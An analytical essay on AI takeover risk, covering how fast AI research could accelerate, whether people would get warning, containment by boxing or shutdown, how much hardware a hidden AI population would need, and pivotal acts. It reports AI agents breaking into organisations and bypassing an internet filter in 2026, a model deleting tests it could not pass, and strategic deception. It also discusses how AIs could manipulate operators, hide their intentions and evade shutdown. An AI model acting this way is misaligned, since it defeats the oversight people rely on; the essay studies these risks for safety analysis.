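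Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a chip can do. People have to do the remaining tasks, and they become the bottleneck because the tasks depend on each other. On his assumptions, even unlimited AI copies that could do half of the tasks would increase research output only about sixfold. If they could do 90 per cent, the limit would be about 370-fold.

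Progress therefore keeps accelerating in this model only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, meaning that each has returns above 1. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty, the acceleration was self-sustaining in 49 per cent of cases.

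Tadepalli's range of estimates for efficiency leaves the warning time almost completely open. If AIs did all the research and the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take 33 months at his central estimate, just under a year at the top of his range, and more than a thousand years at the bottom. He found that the speed of recent efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty, and argued that better data on it would help most to settle the question.

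Tadepalli also left out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully, a software explosion is possible as long as returns to research are high enough. If they can't, adding AI researchers soon stops helping, and progress would explode only if it would have done so with a fixed number of human researchers, which has never happened.

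Cunningham and colleagues looked for evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI was helping engineers, they estimated that each point had raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Anthropic has likewise reported no sustained twofold acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues called their estimate rough and thought the effect was getting stronger, so they did not rule out AI crossing the threshold soon.

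In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Greenblatt's median guess was much higher, with software becoming between a hundred thousand and a million times more efficient in the first year after AI took over AI research. That is 17 to 20 doublings, compared with about four in the simple model with a first doubling of four months and *r* = 1.5.

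The human-level stage could therefore plausibly last several years or a few months, and the data cannot yet rule out either. People outside the companies might also be slow to learn which was happening. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI might improve rapidly at AI research without becoming much better at other work, in which case the acceleration would show up inside the companies well before it affected the economy. They suggest that companies publish figures such as how fast their software efficiency is improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

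### Whether people would recognise the danger

Faster progress would warn people about what AIs could do. People would also need some sign of what the AIs intended, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky are both pessimistic about getting one.

Karnofsky guessed on Cold Takes that there would be some warning signs, but he doubted that people could "nip it in the bud". He compared the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which a discontented population mostly avoids isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then starts fighting quite suddenly when enough people see a chance to win together. He imagined AIs that mostly behaved well while their numbers grew, with scattered incidents that did not persuade the world to stop using them.

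AIs could rebel with little warning even if none of them were brilliant liars. An AI that would rebel only if a million others did has nothing to gain from rebelling alone, so it works normally until it expects the others to join. That expectation may change for many AIs at once, especially if they are copies, and their behaviour beforehand would reveal very little about what they would do afterwards.

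The comparison with human revolutions also gives some reason to hope for warning. Revolutionaries have to find each other, and governments have often discovered plots by reading letters or recruiting informers. Even a sudden revolution usually follows years of visible grievances. Identical copies of an AI might be harder to catch, though, because they would have less need to communicate.

*The Problem*, which MIRI posted on LessWrong in August 2025 as an introduction to the danger, gives another reason why people might miss the signs: the first AIs to plot against their overseers will be bad at it, so their behaviour will look harmless. The essay cites tests in 2024 in which Anthropic and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found early signs of strategic deception. MIRI also warns that training an AI not to have dangerous thoughts may only teach it to hide them,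 in which case the warning signs would seem to go away just as the danger increased.

### The debate over "The Problem"

MIRI's *The Problem* prompted a long argument on LessWrong about whether the human-level stage matters at all. MIRI had written that AI was unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists, and that many problems of aligning a superintelligence do not appear in passively safe systems, so people would have to solve them on the first critical try.

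Greenblatt first objected to the essay's claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. He said this had not happened with chess, essay writing or programming. A defender of the essay agreed that the claim was exaggerated. Another commenter, citing work by the research group AI Impacts, thought that AI typically passed through the human range within ten years, and often within a few.

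Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris, thought that even a few years of warning would change the situation fundamentally. Everyone would see that AI was a huge development. Researchers could study misaligned human-level AIs, test remedies, and use the AIs to work on alignment or guard against more powerful systems. Shlegeris estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. He and Greenblatt still took the danger seriously, and one comment from their side of the argument put the chance of a takeover at about 35 per cent.

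Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress would not remove the first critical try. He asked readers to imagine raising a dragon in a city. However much its keepers learn while it is small, at some point it becomes strong enough to burn the city down, and they find out whether their methods work on a dragon that strong. This happens whether it grows up in a day or in ten years, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred with different owners.

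The example shows that a first critical try would come even if progress were slow, but not that people would fail it. Shlegeris replied that a machine built in America usually works the first time someone switches it on in Australia, because the differences between the two places rarely affect it. To show that the first try would probably fail, Yudkowsky needed to say which differences between weak and powerful AIs would matter and why nobody could prepare for them.

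Shlegeris suggested looking separately at when AIs start wanting to take over and when they become able to:

- If they want to long before they are able to, people can catch them trying and find out which remedies work.
- If they surpass people at everything long before they want to take over, people will have very capable AIs that are still willing to help.
- If both happen at about the same time, people get neither advantage.

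Fast progress makes the last case more likely, because even quite different levels of ability may then be only weeks apart. The debate therefore depends partly on estimates of *r*, although Yudkowsky presented his argument as holding at any speed.

He gave a more detailed answer with invented numbers, in which 24 things change between the period when failures are survivable and the period when they are not. People notice early signs of 12 changes and foresee another 6, but miss the last 6. A third of their safety measures fail because of the changes they missed, and everyone dies.

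One commenter asked why everyone should die if two-thirds of the measures worked. Suppose five measures each have an independent two-thirds chance of working. The chance of success is 13 per cent if all five have to work, but 99.6 per cent if any one is enough. One would be enough if the measures were five separate monitors and the AI had to evade them all. But their failures may not be independent, because an AI clever enough to evade one monitor may be able to evade the rest.

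The amount of warning depends greatly on whether the AI is working against its overseers. Another commenter compared the situation to testing a satellite that runs different code in "test mode" and "launch mode", when engineers are allowed to test only the first. An AI that can tell a real opportunity from a staged one could likewise behave differently in each. Shlegeris agreed that the situation would be frightening if the AIs were adversaries, since they might show their intentions only when they could succeed. He wanted to use the period before then to make sure that they weren't adversaries.

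A separate post, *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence), collects similar criticisms from reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote that people would first align an AI slightly weaker than human-level, then use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on, so they would not have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. He quoted Christiano, who agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but thinks they can learn something from earlier experiments.

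A commenter on that post defended Yudkowsky with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets, and the seals failed all at once, which shows that gradual changes in conditions can cause a sudden disaster. But space shuttles had flown 24 missions before that one, so the example also suggests that engineers can often succeed with a dangerous technology before they fail.

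*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an imagined dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist insists that nearly all AIs that seem aligned while weak will turn on people when they are strong, however slow the transition. The optimist accepts that the risk is real but asks why anyone should be so sure it is high.

Shlegeris made the stronger argument about whether time could help, since Yudkowsky's example gives no reason to think that three years of experiments would be useless. But neither Shlegeris nor MacAskill showed that people would get those years. They also assumed that human-level AIs would be weak enough to study and use with reasonable safety. If Karnofsky is right, a large enough population of them could overpower humanity without superintelligence, and the first critical try might come during the period meant to prepare people for it.

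In his other reply, Yudkowsky questioned whether people would act on warnings. He pointed out that Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was deleting tests its code could not pass instead of fixing the code, and asked where the worldwide halt was. Someone answered that this was no surprise because researchers had predicted this sort of cheating for years. Yudkowsky thought that what people could have discovered in time was irrelevant, because the outcome depends on what they actually notice and do.

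### Whether warnings lead to action

Soares had argued this at length in an October 2022 LessWrong post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. A "warning shot" is a survivable AI disaster serious enough to alarm people. He compared it to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Even so, governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Far more money depends on AI than on such research, so he expected governments to do even less after a warning about AI.

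Nobody has established that laboratory research caused the pandemic, so governments could reasonably disagree about what it was a warning of. An AI company can often trace an incident to a particular system, which weakens the comparison. Soares was also writing mainly about governments, and AI developers may react sooner.

The events of 2026 are the best test so far of how much warning there would be. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning that prepared models for release.

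OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 1 September it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking ability in its safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later, with the most powerful hacking abilities restricted.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

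OpenAI's next pause was much broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools.

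The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ says* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

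These pauses count against the idea that companies would ignore warnings. Both companies interrupted valuable work, and OpenAI did more after the second round of incidents than after the first. OpenAI stopped a training run because an agent had contacted a chatbot, although MIRI had worried that people would dismiss clumsy early misbehaviour as harmless.

Soares's prediction still looks fairly accurate. The summer pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI's September pause did not bind anyone else, and on 30 September Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. The US government's main response by the end of the month was a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which six technology companies signed.

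Short pauses also gain little time if progress is fast. In the simple model, a two-week pause is about an eighth as long as the first four-month doubling. The time is useful only if researchers can find and fix the fault before they resume, and if other developers do not overtake them during the pause.

All of these incidents were also ones that patient AIs would avoid, because the agents acted while still too weak to gain anything lasting. AIs that followed Karnofsky's pattern would do their jobs until they could win, and a company that used incidents to decide when to pause might see no reason to do so.

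## Whether the AI could be contained

If patient AIs gave no warning before they rebelled, people would depend on whatever limits were already in place. Those limits might involve keeping an AI on an isolated computer and controlling its output, or letting it work in the world and switching it off if it caused trouble. Yudkowsky's objections apply mainly to isolation, and Karnofsky's to switching it off.

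### The people who read the output

AI safety researchers call isolating an AI "boxing". A boxed AI has no internet connection and no robots, and perhaps only a screen on which its operators read its answers. In point 10 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape with only a screen, because whoever reads its answers can act in the outside world. He thinks escape is especially likely because developers train such systems on terabytes of internet text, from which an AI can learn a great deal about people and how they build AI.

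Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving the answers unread, since much of training consists of judging them. Yudkowsky's main claim in point 10 is that nobody can make a dangerous AI safe by running it, checking whether its answers deceive or kill the operators, and correcting it each time. The corrections have to happen while the AI is still too weak to do harm.

In point 36, Yudkowsky argues that operators could not protect themselves from a superintelligence just by being careful. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the full design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then. Yudkowsky thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly, and gives optical illusions, hypnosis and afterimages as examples of how oddly minds can behave. A superintelligence might therefore manipulate an operator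 by a method the operator would not recognise even while reading it. He concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak AIs, because "the human operators are not secure systems".

His examples only weakly support his conclusion. An optical illusion can make someone misjudge the length of a line, but that is very different from making them connect a computer to the internet. Ordinary fraud is better evidence, since fraudsters often persuade people to hand over their savings using only written messages. A much cleverer system might not need anything as strange as hypnosis. But nobody knows how often it would succeed against trained operators who expected it to try.

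Yudkowsky allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe. This suggests that developers could contain an AI more securely by restricting it to answers that leave little room for manipulation, such as a mathematical proof that an ordinary computer program can check. Such an AI would be much less useful. The restrictions also would not stop another developer from running a similar system without them, which is Yudkowsky's usual reply to such proposals.

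Neither point implies that boxing would fail against a human-level AI. Point 30 comes closer. In it, Yudkowsky observes that nobody could be sure of understanding every effect of a plan written by a hostile human as clever as themselves. This is true, and a dishonest expert can hide a flaw in a report. But organisations that don't understand everything their experts write still cope fairly well with dishonest ones, by getting second opinions and limiting what any one person can do alone.

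Large numbers would not help boxed human-level copies much either. Suppose a copy has a one in 100,000 chance of persuading an operator to break the rules in each conversation. A million conversations would produce about ten successes, but also about 999,990 failures, some of which operators would surely report. A superintelligence that succeeded the first time would leave no failed attempts to report. Monitoring conversations therefore works well against many human-level AIs but poorly against a single system much smarter than its operators.

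Few developers would want to isolate a whole population of AI copies from the outside world. The copies would be valuable because they could write to customers, run software and manage businesses, and isolation would prevent most of that.

### Why people might not switch off the servers

Karnofsky accepted on Cold Takes that people's ability to disconnect servers would make a takeover harder. If everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could greatly reduce the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few areas that held most of the servers. To win, the AIs would need computers that people could not or would not switch off. He described two situations in which they might get them, and called both speculative.

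In the first, people create a huge number of AIs because it is profitable, and come to depend on them for running companies, machinery and perhaps military equipment. A company that switched off its AIs would then lose much of its workforce and give competitors that kept theirs an advantage. Karnofsky also thought that if people shut down only the AIs they caught rebelling, they might struggle to get any useful work from their remaining machines, and the AIs that had escaped control could outgrow them.

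People might also disagree about whether there was an emergency. Karnofsky imagined a site where the AIs were clearly gathering resources and behaving unethically, but the full scale of the threat was uncertain. By the time it became certain, governments might hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today.

Society could still tolerate switching off AI. OpenAI has around a billion users, according to Epoch AI, so a complete shutdown would be very disruptive, but most of those people could still do their jobs. OpenAI's broad pause in September 2026 also showed that a company can restrict its best models at short notice. A shutdown would be much harder if hospitals, power companies and armies had dismissed the staff who knew how to work without AI. How disruptive it would be therefore depends partly on whether organisations keep those staff, which they can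 decide long before any AI is dangerous.

In Karnofsky's second situation, people are cautious and let human-level AI use only a tiny share of the world's computing power. He thought this would be more dangerous in many ways, and quoted Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could run a few copies of itself, which could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies. They would have little competition for the computers because there would be few other AIs.

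This situation requires a first AI that can get free and stay free. AI models' success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, but the institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did get past a real company's security, though they do not seem to have been seeking independence.

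Having few AIs and few chips for them to spread to could avoid the risks in both of Karnofsky's situations, where heavy use of AI makes a shutdown expensive and light use leaves computers free for an escaped AI. Companies buy AI chips because AI is profitable, so this combination is unlikely unless governments limit the chips themselves, perhaps through an international agreement.

### How much hardware a hidden population would need

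Whether AIs could hide from a shutdown depends on how many chips and how much electricity they need. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a central estimate of 7 million digital workers on about 480,000 H100 equivalents, so a million workers would need about 69,000.

On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100 equivalents works out at about 1.12 kilowatts each, so a million workers would need about 77 megawatts. The answer is very different at either end of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval:

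| Workers that 480,000 H100 equivalents can run | H100 equivalents for a million workers | Power for a million workers | Workers that 10,000 H100 equivalents can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1.2 million | 1.3 gigawatts | 8,300 |
| 7 million | 69,000 | 77 megawatts | 146,000 |
| 300 million | 1,600 | Under 2 megawatts | 6.3 million |

These figures probably leave out cooling. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts most likely covers only the computing equipment, and it estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. With these included, a data centre for a million workers would need 92 to 115 megawatts in the central case. For comparison, 50 megawatts is enough for a small city such as Albany, New York, and 1,000 megawatts for one the size of San Diego.

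*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. A data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which is few enough for investigators to check each one. It also suggests studying power grids for unexplained demand, and relying on spies and whistleblowers. All of this is harder for smaller sites, because there are far more small buildings to check and each site has fewer employees who might talk.

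A million AI workers could hardly be hidden if together they drew 1.3 gigawatts, but they could be if they drew less than 2 megawatts. In the central case, one large site would be easy to find, while seven sites of about 10 megawatts each would be near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The uncertainty about how much computing each worker needs affects whether they could be hidden more than any detail of the search does.

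Concealment also gets easier over time. The computing that chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, the 77 megawatts in the central case would fall to 10 in a little over four years, even if AI software did not improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous work needs less computing, authorities will lose the ability to find hidden sites before they lose the ability to monitor known sites or track new chips.

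At the central rate, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 21 million H100 equivalents and 23 gigawatts. Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. With current technology, a population large enough to rival humanity would have to run in known data centres, doing work that people had given it. Satellites would not help, because people would already know where the AIs were but would need to find out what they were doing.

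A hidden population of AI copies would have to start small and grow. Epoch AI estimates that computing power cost about $2 per H100 equivalent per hour in 2024. At that price, running one digital worker would cost about $1,200 a year in the central case, so a worker that earned $12,000 a year could pay for ten. Over the whole interval, the annual cost ranges from $28 to about $21,000, so the population could grow extremely fast, or its growth could depend on each copy finding fairly well-paid work.

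However, most of the world's AI chips are already in use. Many of those that the leading AI developers do not use are probably running smaller companies' models, video generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Epoch AI reports that chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 because supply was tight. An escaped AI that tried to grow by renting computers would have to outbid existing customers, which would slow it down.

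### Who controls the chips

A few companies could switch off most of the world's AI. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

Most of the hardware was also in one country. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, according to Epoch AI. These figures are by location, so they are not directly comparable with the ownership figures.

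OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. The owner of a data centre could therefore cut off a dangerous population of AIs even if their developer hesitated. This is only a modest safeguard, because the owner, like the developer, would lose money by doing so.

If the five largest owners switched off all their chips, the remaining 29 per cent would equal about 5.8 million H100s, enough in the central case to run about 85 million digital workers. The AIs would still have to get access to those chips, most of which have other users. But because a partial shutdown could leave room for so many AIs, people would need to know where nearly all the chips are.

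At present they do not. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies, and another 1.1 million to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Smaller companies own some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI relies on public information, so governments with their own satellites and the power to demand records could presumably find much more.

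Smuggling suggests that chips can disappear from official view. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100 equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and news reports account for nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's median guess was that the authorities and journalists had detected only a quarter of the diverted chips.

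In the central case, 660,000 H100 equivalents could run almost 10 million digital workers. The smugglers were people with buyers waiting, so they are a fair comparison for the human allies in Karnofsky's account. But the comparison exaggerates how easily an AI could hide, because selling these chips is legal within China, and people there may know where the chips went even if American officials do not.

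New chips are much easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a known data centre. The longer governments wait to start, the more untracked chips there will be.

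### Which measures help

Better computer security would help whether Yudkowsky or Karnofsky is right. A human-level AI would find it harder to escape into a world full of available computers. An AI would also find it harder to take over enough machines to build something smarter than itself, a route to disaster that Yudkowsky lists. This protection would weaken if AI became much better at finding security flaws than the people and systems defending against it.

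Keeping track of chips is also useful in both cases, but more so against a population of copies, because it limits how many can run where nobody can switch them off. Against a superintelligence, it would help mainly by limiting who could train one, because a finished superintelligence might need very little hardware. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sable escapes to 2,000 processors, which would use only 2 or 3 megawatts if they were H100s. If it had still needed the 200,000 processors of its first night, it would have used around 260 megawatts and been much easier to find. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what a real superintelligence would need.

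Four measures help mainly against a population of human-level copies: planning for an emergency shutdown, checking who is renting large amounts of computing power, keeping staff who can work without AI, and keeping AIs away from weapons. These measures help people act once they notice a danger, or limit what the AIs could do in the meantime. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to win without anyone noticing, using its own technology, so he would expect such measures to do little against it.

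Boxing is useful for testing human-level AIs before anyone deploys them, and for training AIs that are still weak. It becomes less reliable as an AI becomes smarter than its operators, who may not be able to tell when this has happened because a capable AI could hide its abilities. If Yudkowsky is right, none of these methods could contain a misaligned superintelligence, and people would have to make sure nobody ever ran one.

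## Whether a pivotal act is needed

Preventing anyone from ever running a misaligned superintelligence would mean stopping every developer in the world, including those who see no danger. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that only a very powerful AI could do this, so someone would first have to build one and align it correctly. Karnofsky's argument about numbers suggests that a large population of trustworthy human-level AIs might instead protect people without any superintelligence.

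### Why Yudkowsky thought someone would have to act

His reasoning runs through six of the list's points:

1. The ability to build an AI that could destroy the world will spread. Two years after the leading developer has it, five others will have it too (point 4).
2. If every powerful developer held back, weaker ones would still get there later, because the computing power needed keeps falling. Restraint only postpones the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth (point 4).
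3. Building an AI too weak to be dangerous solves nothing, because someone else will build a stronger one (point 5).
4. So while only one or a few developers have such an AI, someone must use it to stop all the others. This is the pivotal act (point 6).
5. People cannot do this today, so the AI would have to find a way that they could not have found themselves. No AI that can do so is passively safe (point 7).
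6. People could not make the plan safe by checking it first, because they would not understand all of its effects (point 30).
7. The developer must therefore run an AI that is able to kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that (point 9).

Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively keep it stable. A sponge is passively safe, he wrote, but building one does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example of an incautious developer was Facebook AI Research, part of what is now Meta, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining AI safety.

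He applied the same reasoning to warnings. If researchers learned to read an AI's thoughts and found a moderately capable system planning to kill people, Google's DeepMind might refuse to run it. But nobody would learn from this how to build a stronger AI without such plans, and a less careful developer would go ahead two years later.

An AI also couldn't practise stopping every other developer. AI systems usually learn a difficult task through a great many attempts, but people would notice repeated failures at this one. The AI would have to learn on safer tasks and then succeed at a very different one.

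### What "burn all GPUs" was for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which nanomachines find and destroy every graphics processor in the world. He offered it as a mild overestimate of the power someone would need to prevent the world's destruction six months or three years later. He did not propose doing it, and he thought hunting for chips in such a complicated environment would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He also thought every known pivotal act was too extreme for mainstream politics to discuss, so he chose one he could honestly say he didn't advocate.

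Yudkowsky used the example of shutting down all the world's GPUs to test alignment proposals. He asked how a proposal could align an AI able to do this, and found that the system was usually either too weak or no longer easy to align. For instance, an AI used only to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on social media could be safe and useful, but it would not stop another developer from building a dangerous system.

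He did not calculate the minimum power a pivotal act would require, which depends heavily on how many people would resist it. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If they and their governments agreed to switch off their chips, most of the task would require no AI. Burning GPUs with nanomachines better indicates how much power someone would need if almost everyone else opposed them.

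### Two thresholds

Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether AIs would need more ability to overpower humanity than trustworthy AIs would need to stop anyone else's AI from doing so. If they would, a developer could build an AI strong enough to protect people but too weak to threaten them. Yudkowsky called protection by such an AI a "pivotal weak act" and said that nothing like it exists.

According to the population argument, AIs about as capable as a skilled person could overpower humanity if there were enough copies. Enough copies at that level may also be able to protect humanity. People fail at many things because they have too few skilled workers. More workers might therefore let them stop dangerous AI projects that they cannot stop now, although Yudkowsky assumed they would need an AI that can think of something they cannot. People already know how to inspect data centres, look for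 security flaws in software and review what other AIs are doing. Many workers can also share these jobs easily, unlike the design of a new weapon.

Unlike hostile AIs, trusted ones would also not need to hide or find a secret base, and they could leave physical work to police officers and inspectors instead of waiting for robots.

Protection has to work every time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a population of trusted AIs has a 95 per cent chance of catching each dangerous project. If there are twenty projects and the chances are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of catching them all. At 99.9 per cent per project, this rises to 98 per cent. More copies would help if the AIs were missing projects because too few of them were looking, but not if nobody knew what a dangerous project looked like.

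More copies would also do little to overcome a refusal to cooperate. A country that won't admit inspectors can refuse them however many there are, and it would then have to be persuaded or forced. Yudkowsky's observation that opponents are on roughly the same level also still applies, since other developers would soon have human-level AIs of their own. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11 to 15 per cent of the AI computing power in operation worldwide. If all AIs were equally capable and efficient, its copies would be greatly outnumbered once everyone else could run human-level AI too.

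The first developer could avoid this by acting before the others caught up. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post about the likely size of the first AGI population, pointed out that this size matters mainly if the developer acts at once. If the number of copies grew fiftyfold in a year, as it would with the efficiency gains that Greenblatt supposed, a developer that started with a tenth as many copies would reach the larger starting number in about seven months. Over a two-year lead, the starting number would hardly matter. It would matter much more to a developer planning to act within weeks, but that developer would have had very little time to find out whether the copies were trustworthy.

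### Whether human-level protectors would be safe

A population of trusted AIs large enough to protect the world would not be passively safe. If Karnofsky is right, several hundred million human-level AIs could overpower humanity. If the trusted AIs turned out to be misaligned, people would already have given them much of the access that the hostile copies in his scenario would need to obtain. They might, for example, have permission to enter data centres, examine private software and order shutdowns.

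The population argument therefore does not change Yudkowsky's main conclusion, because people would still have to make the AIs trustworthy before relying on them. But the AIs they would have to trust would be human-level ones, which cannot make the verified bargains that Yudkowsky expected between superintelligences. People can also understand most of these AIs' work and check some of it directly, for example by visiting a data centre that an AI has reported on.

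The developer could also keep the copies separate, so that each saw only a small part of the work and people combined the results. The copies could then do a great deal of good together without any one of them being able to do much harm alone. People would have to maintain the separation, because the danger would return if the copies found a way to coordinate. This makes the arrangement closer to Yudkowsky's nuclear core than to passive safety. It is still a real improvement on his version of the problem, because people know more about running organisations whose members might be dishonest than about controlling a superintelligence.

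If enough human-level AIs could overpower humanity but only a superintelligence could protect it, people would face the danger before AI could help. Much would then depend on what people could do without AI.

### Karnofsky's race through a minefield

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) called the choice facing the first developer the "deployment problem". The developer may cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, or let someone less careful cause one by moving too slowly. He compared this to a race through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the racers.

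He hoped that the cautious companies and governments would together always have enough power to contain the incautious ones. They could improve alignment and demonstrate the dangers to others. They could also make deals, or even merge, to avoid racing each other. They could share safety findings while protecting their most dangerous models from theft. Governments could watch for dangerous projects around the world and stop them.

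Safe AIs could also help with defence by finding and fixing security flaws before hostile AIs of similar ability could exploit them. They would compete with hostile AIs for money and allies too. This competition would hinder a population of human-level AIs, which would need both, more than it would hinder a superintelligence.

*Racing through a minefield* condenses a longer analysis that Karnofsky published that September. In that analysis, he imagined a company called Magma that could build transformative AI within a year and had six months to two years before anyone else could deploy something comparable. His range includes Yudkowsky's two years, so the two do not seem to disagree much about how quickly others would catch up.

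Karnofsky also imagined an international agency that would monitor AI projects. Until Magma had an AI that was both powerful and trustworthy, the company would focus on alignment and security, and the agency on monitoring and good safety practices. Afterwards, they would use Magma's AIs to protect the world from less careful developers. Magma would also try to turn the popularity of its safe AIs into a lasting advantage by using the income and research to build better ones.

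If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. Magma's AIs might help by developing surveillance or weapons. Karnofsky thought that, as a last resort, Magma might deploy an AI with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned if other developers were about to deploy something worse. He warned that developers would naturally be biased towards thinking the world was better off if they acted first.

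Karnofsky did not rule out something very like a pivotal act, but he treated it as an emergency measure for governments to use if a long series of smaller measures failed. Whether the smaller measures would be enough depends on how much power the cautious side has. He admitted that even if making an AI safe took only about 10 per cent more effort, the situation would still be nerve-racking, because so many developers might not bother.

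He had illustrated the danger of racing with two companies that both wanted to slow down but feared each other. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, and in an interview that month (Wiblin, 2025) he strongly rejected the common view that everyone in AI wants to slow down and races only because they feel forced to. If he is right, some developers would race even if they were reassured about their rivals. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that voluntary restraint cannot hold, though it does not show that only an AI could stop those developers.

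### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

In April 2022, two months before Yudkowsky published his list, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised people who wanted an AI company to shut down all its competitors by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated this. He was referring to methods such as hacking competitors, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them and threatening them.

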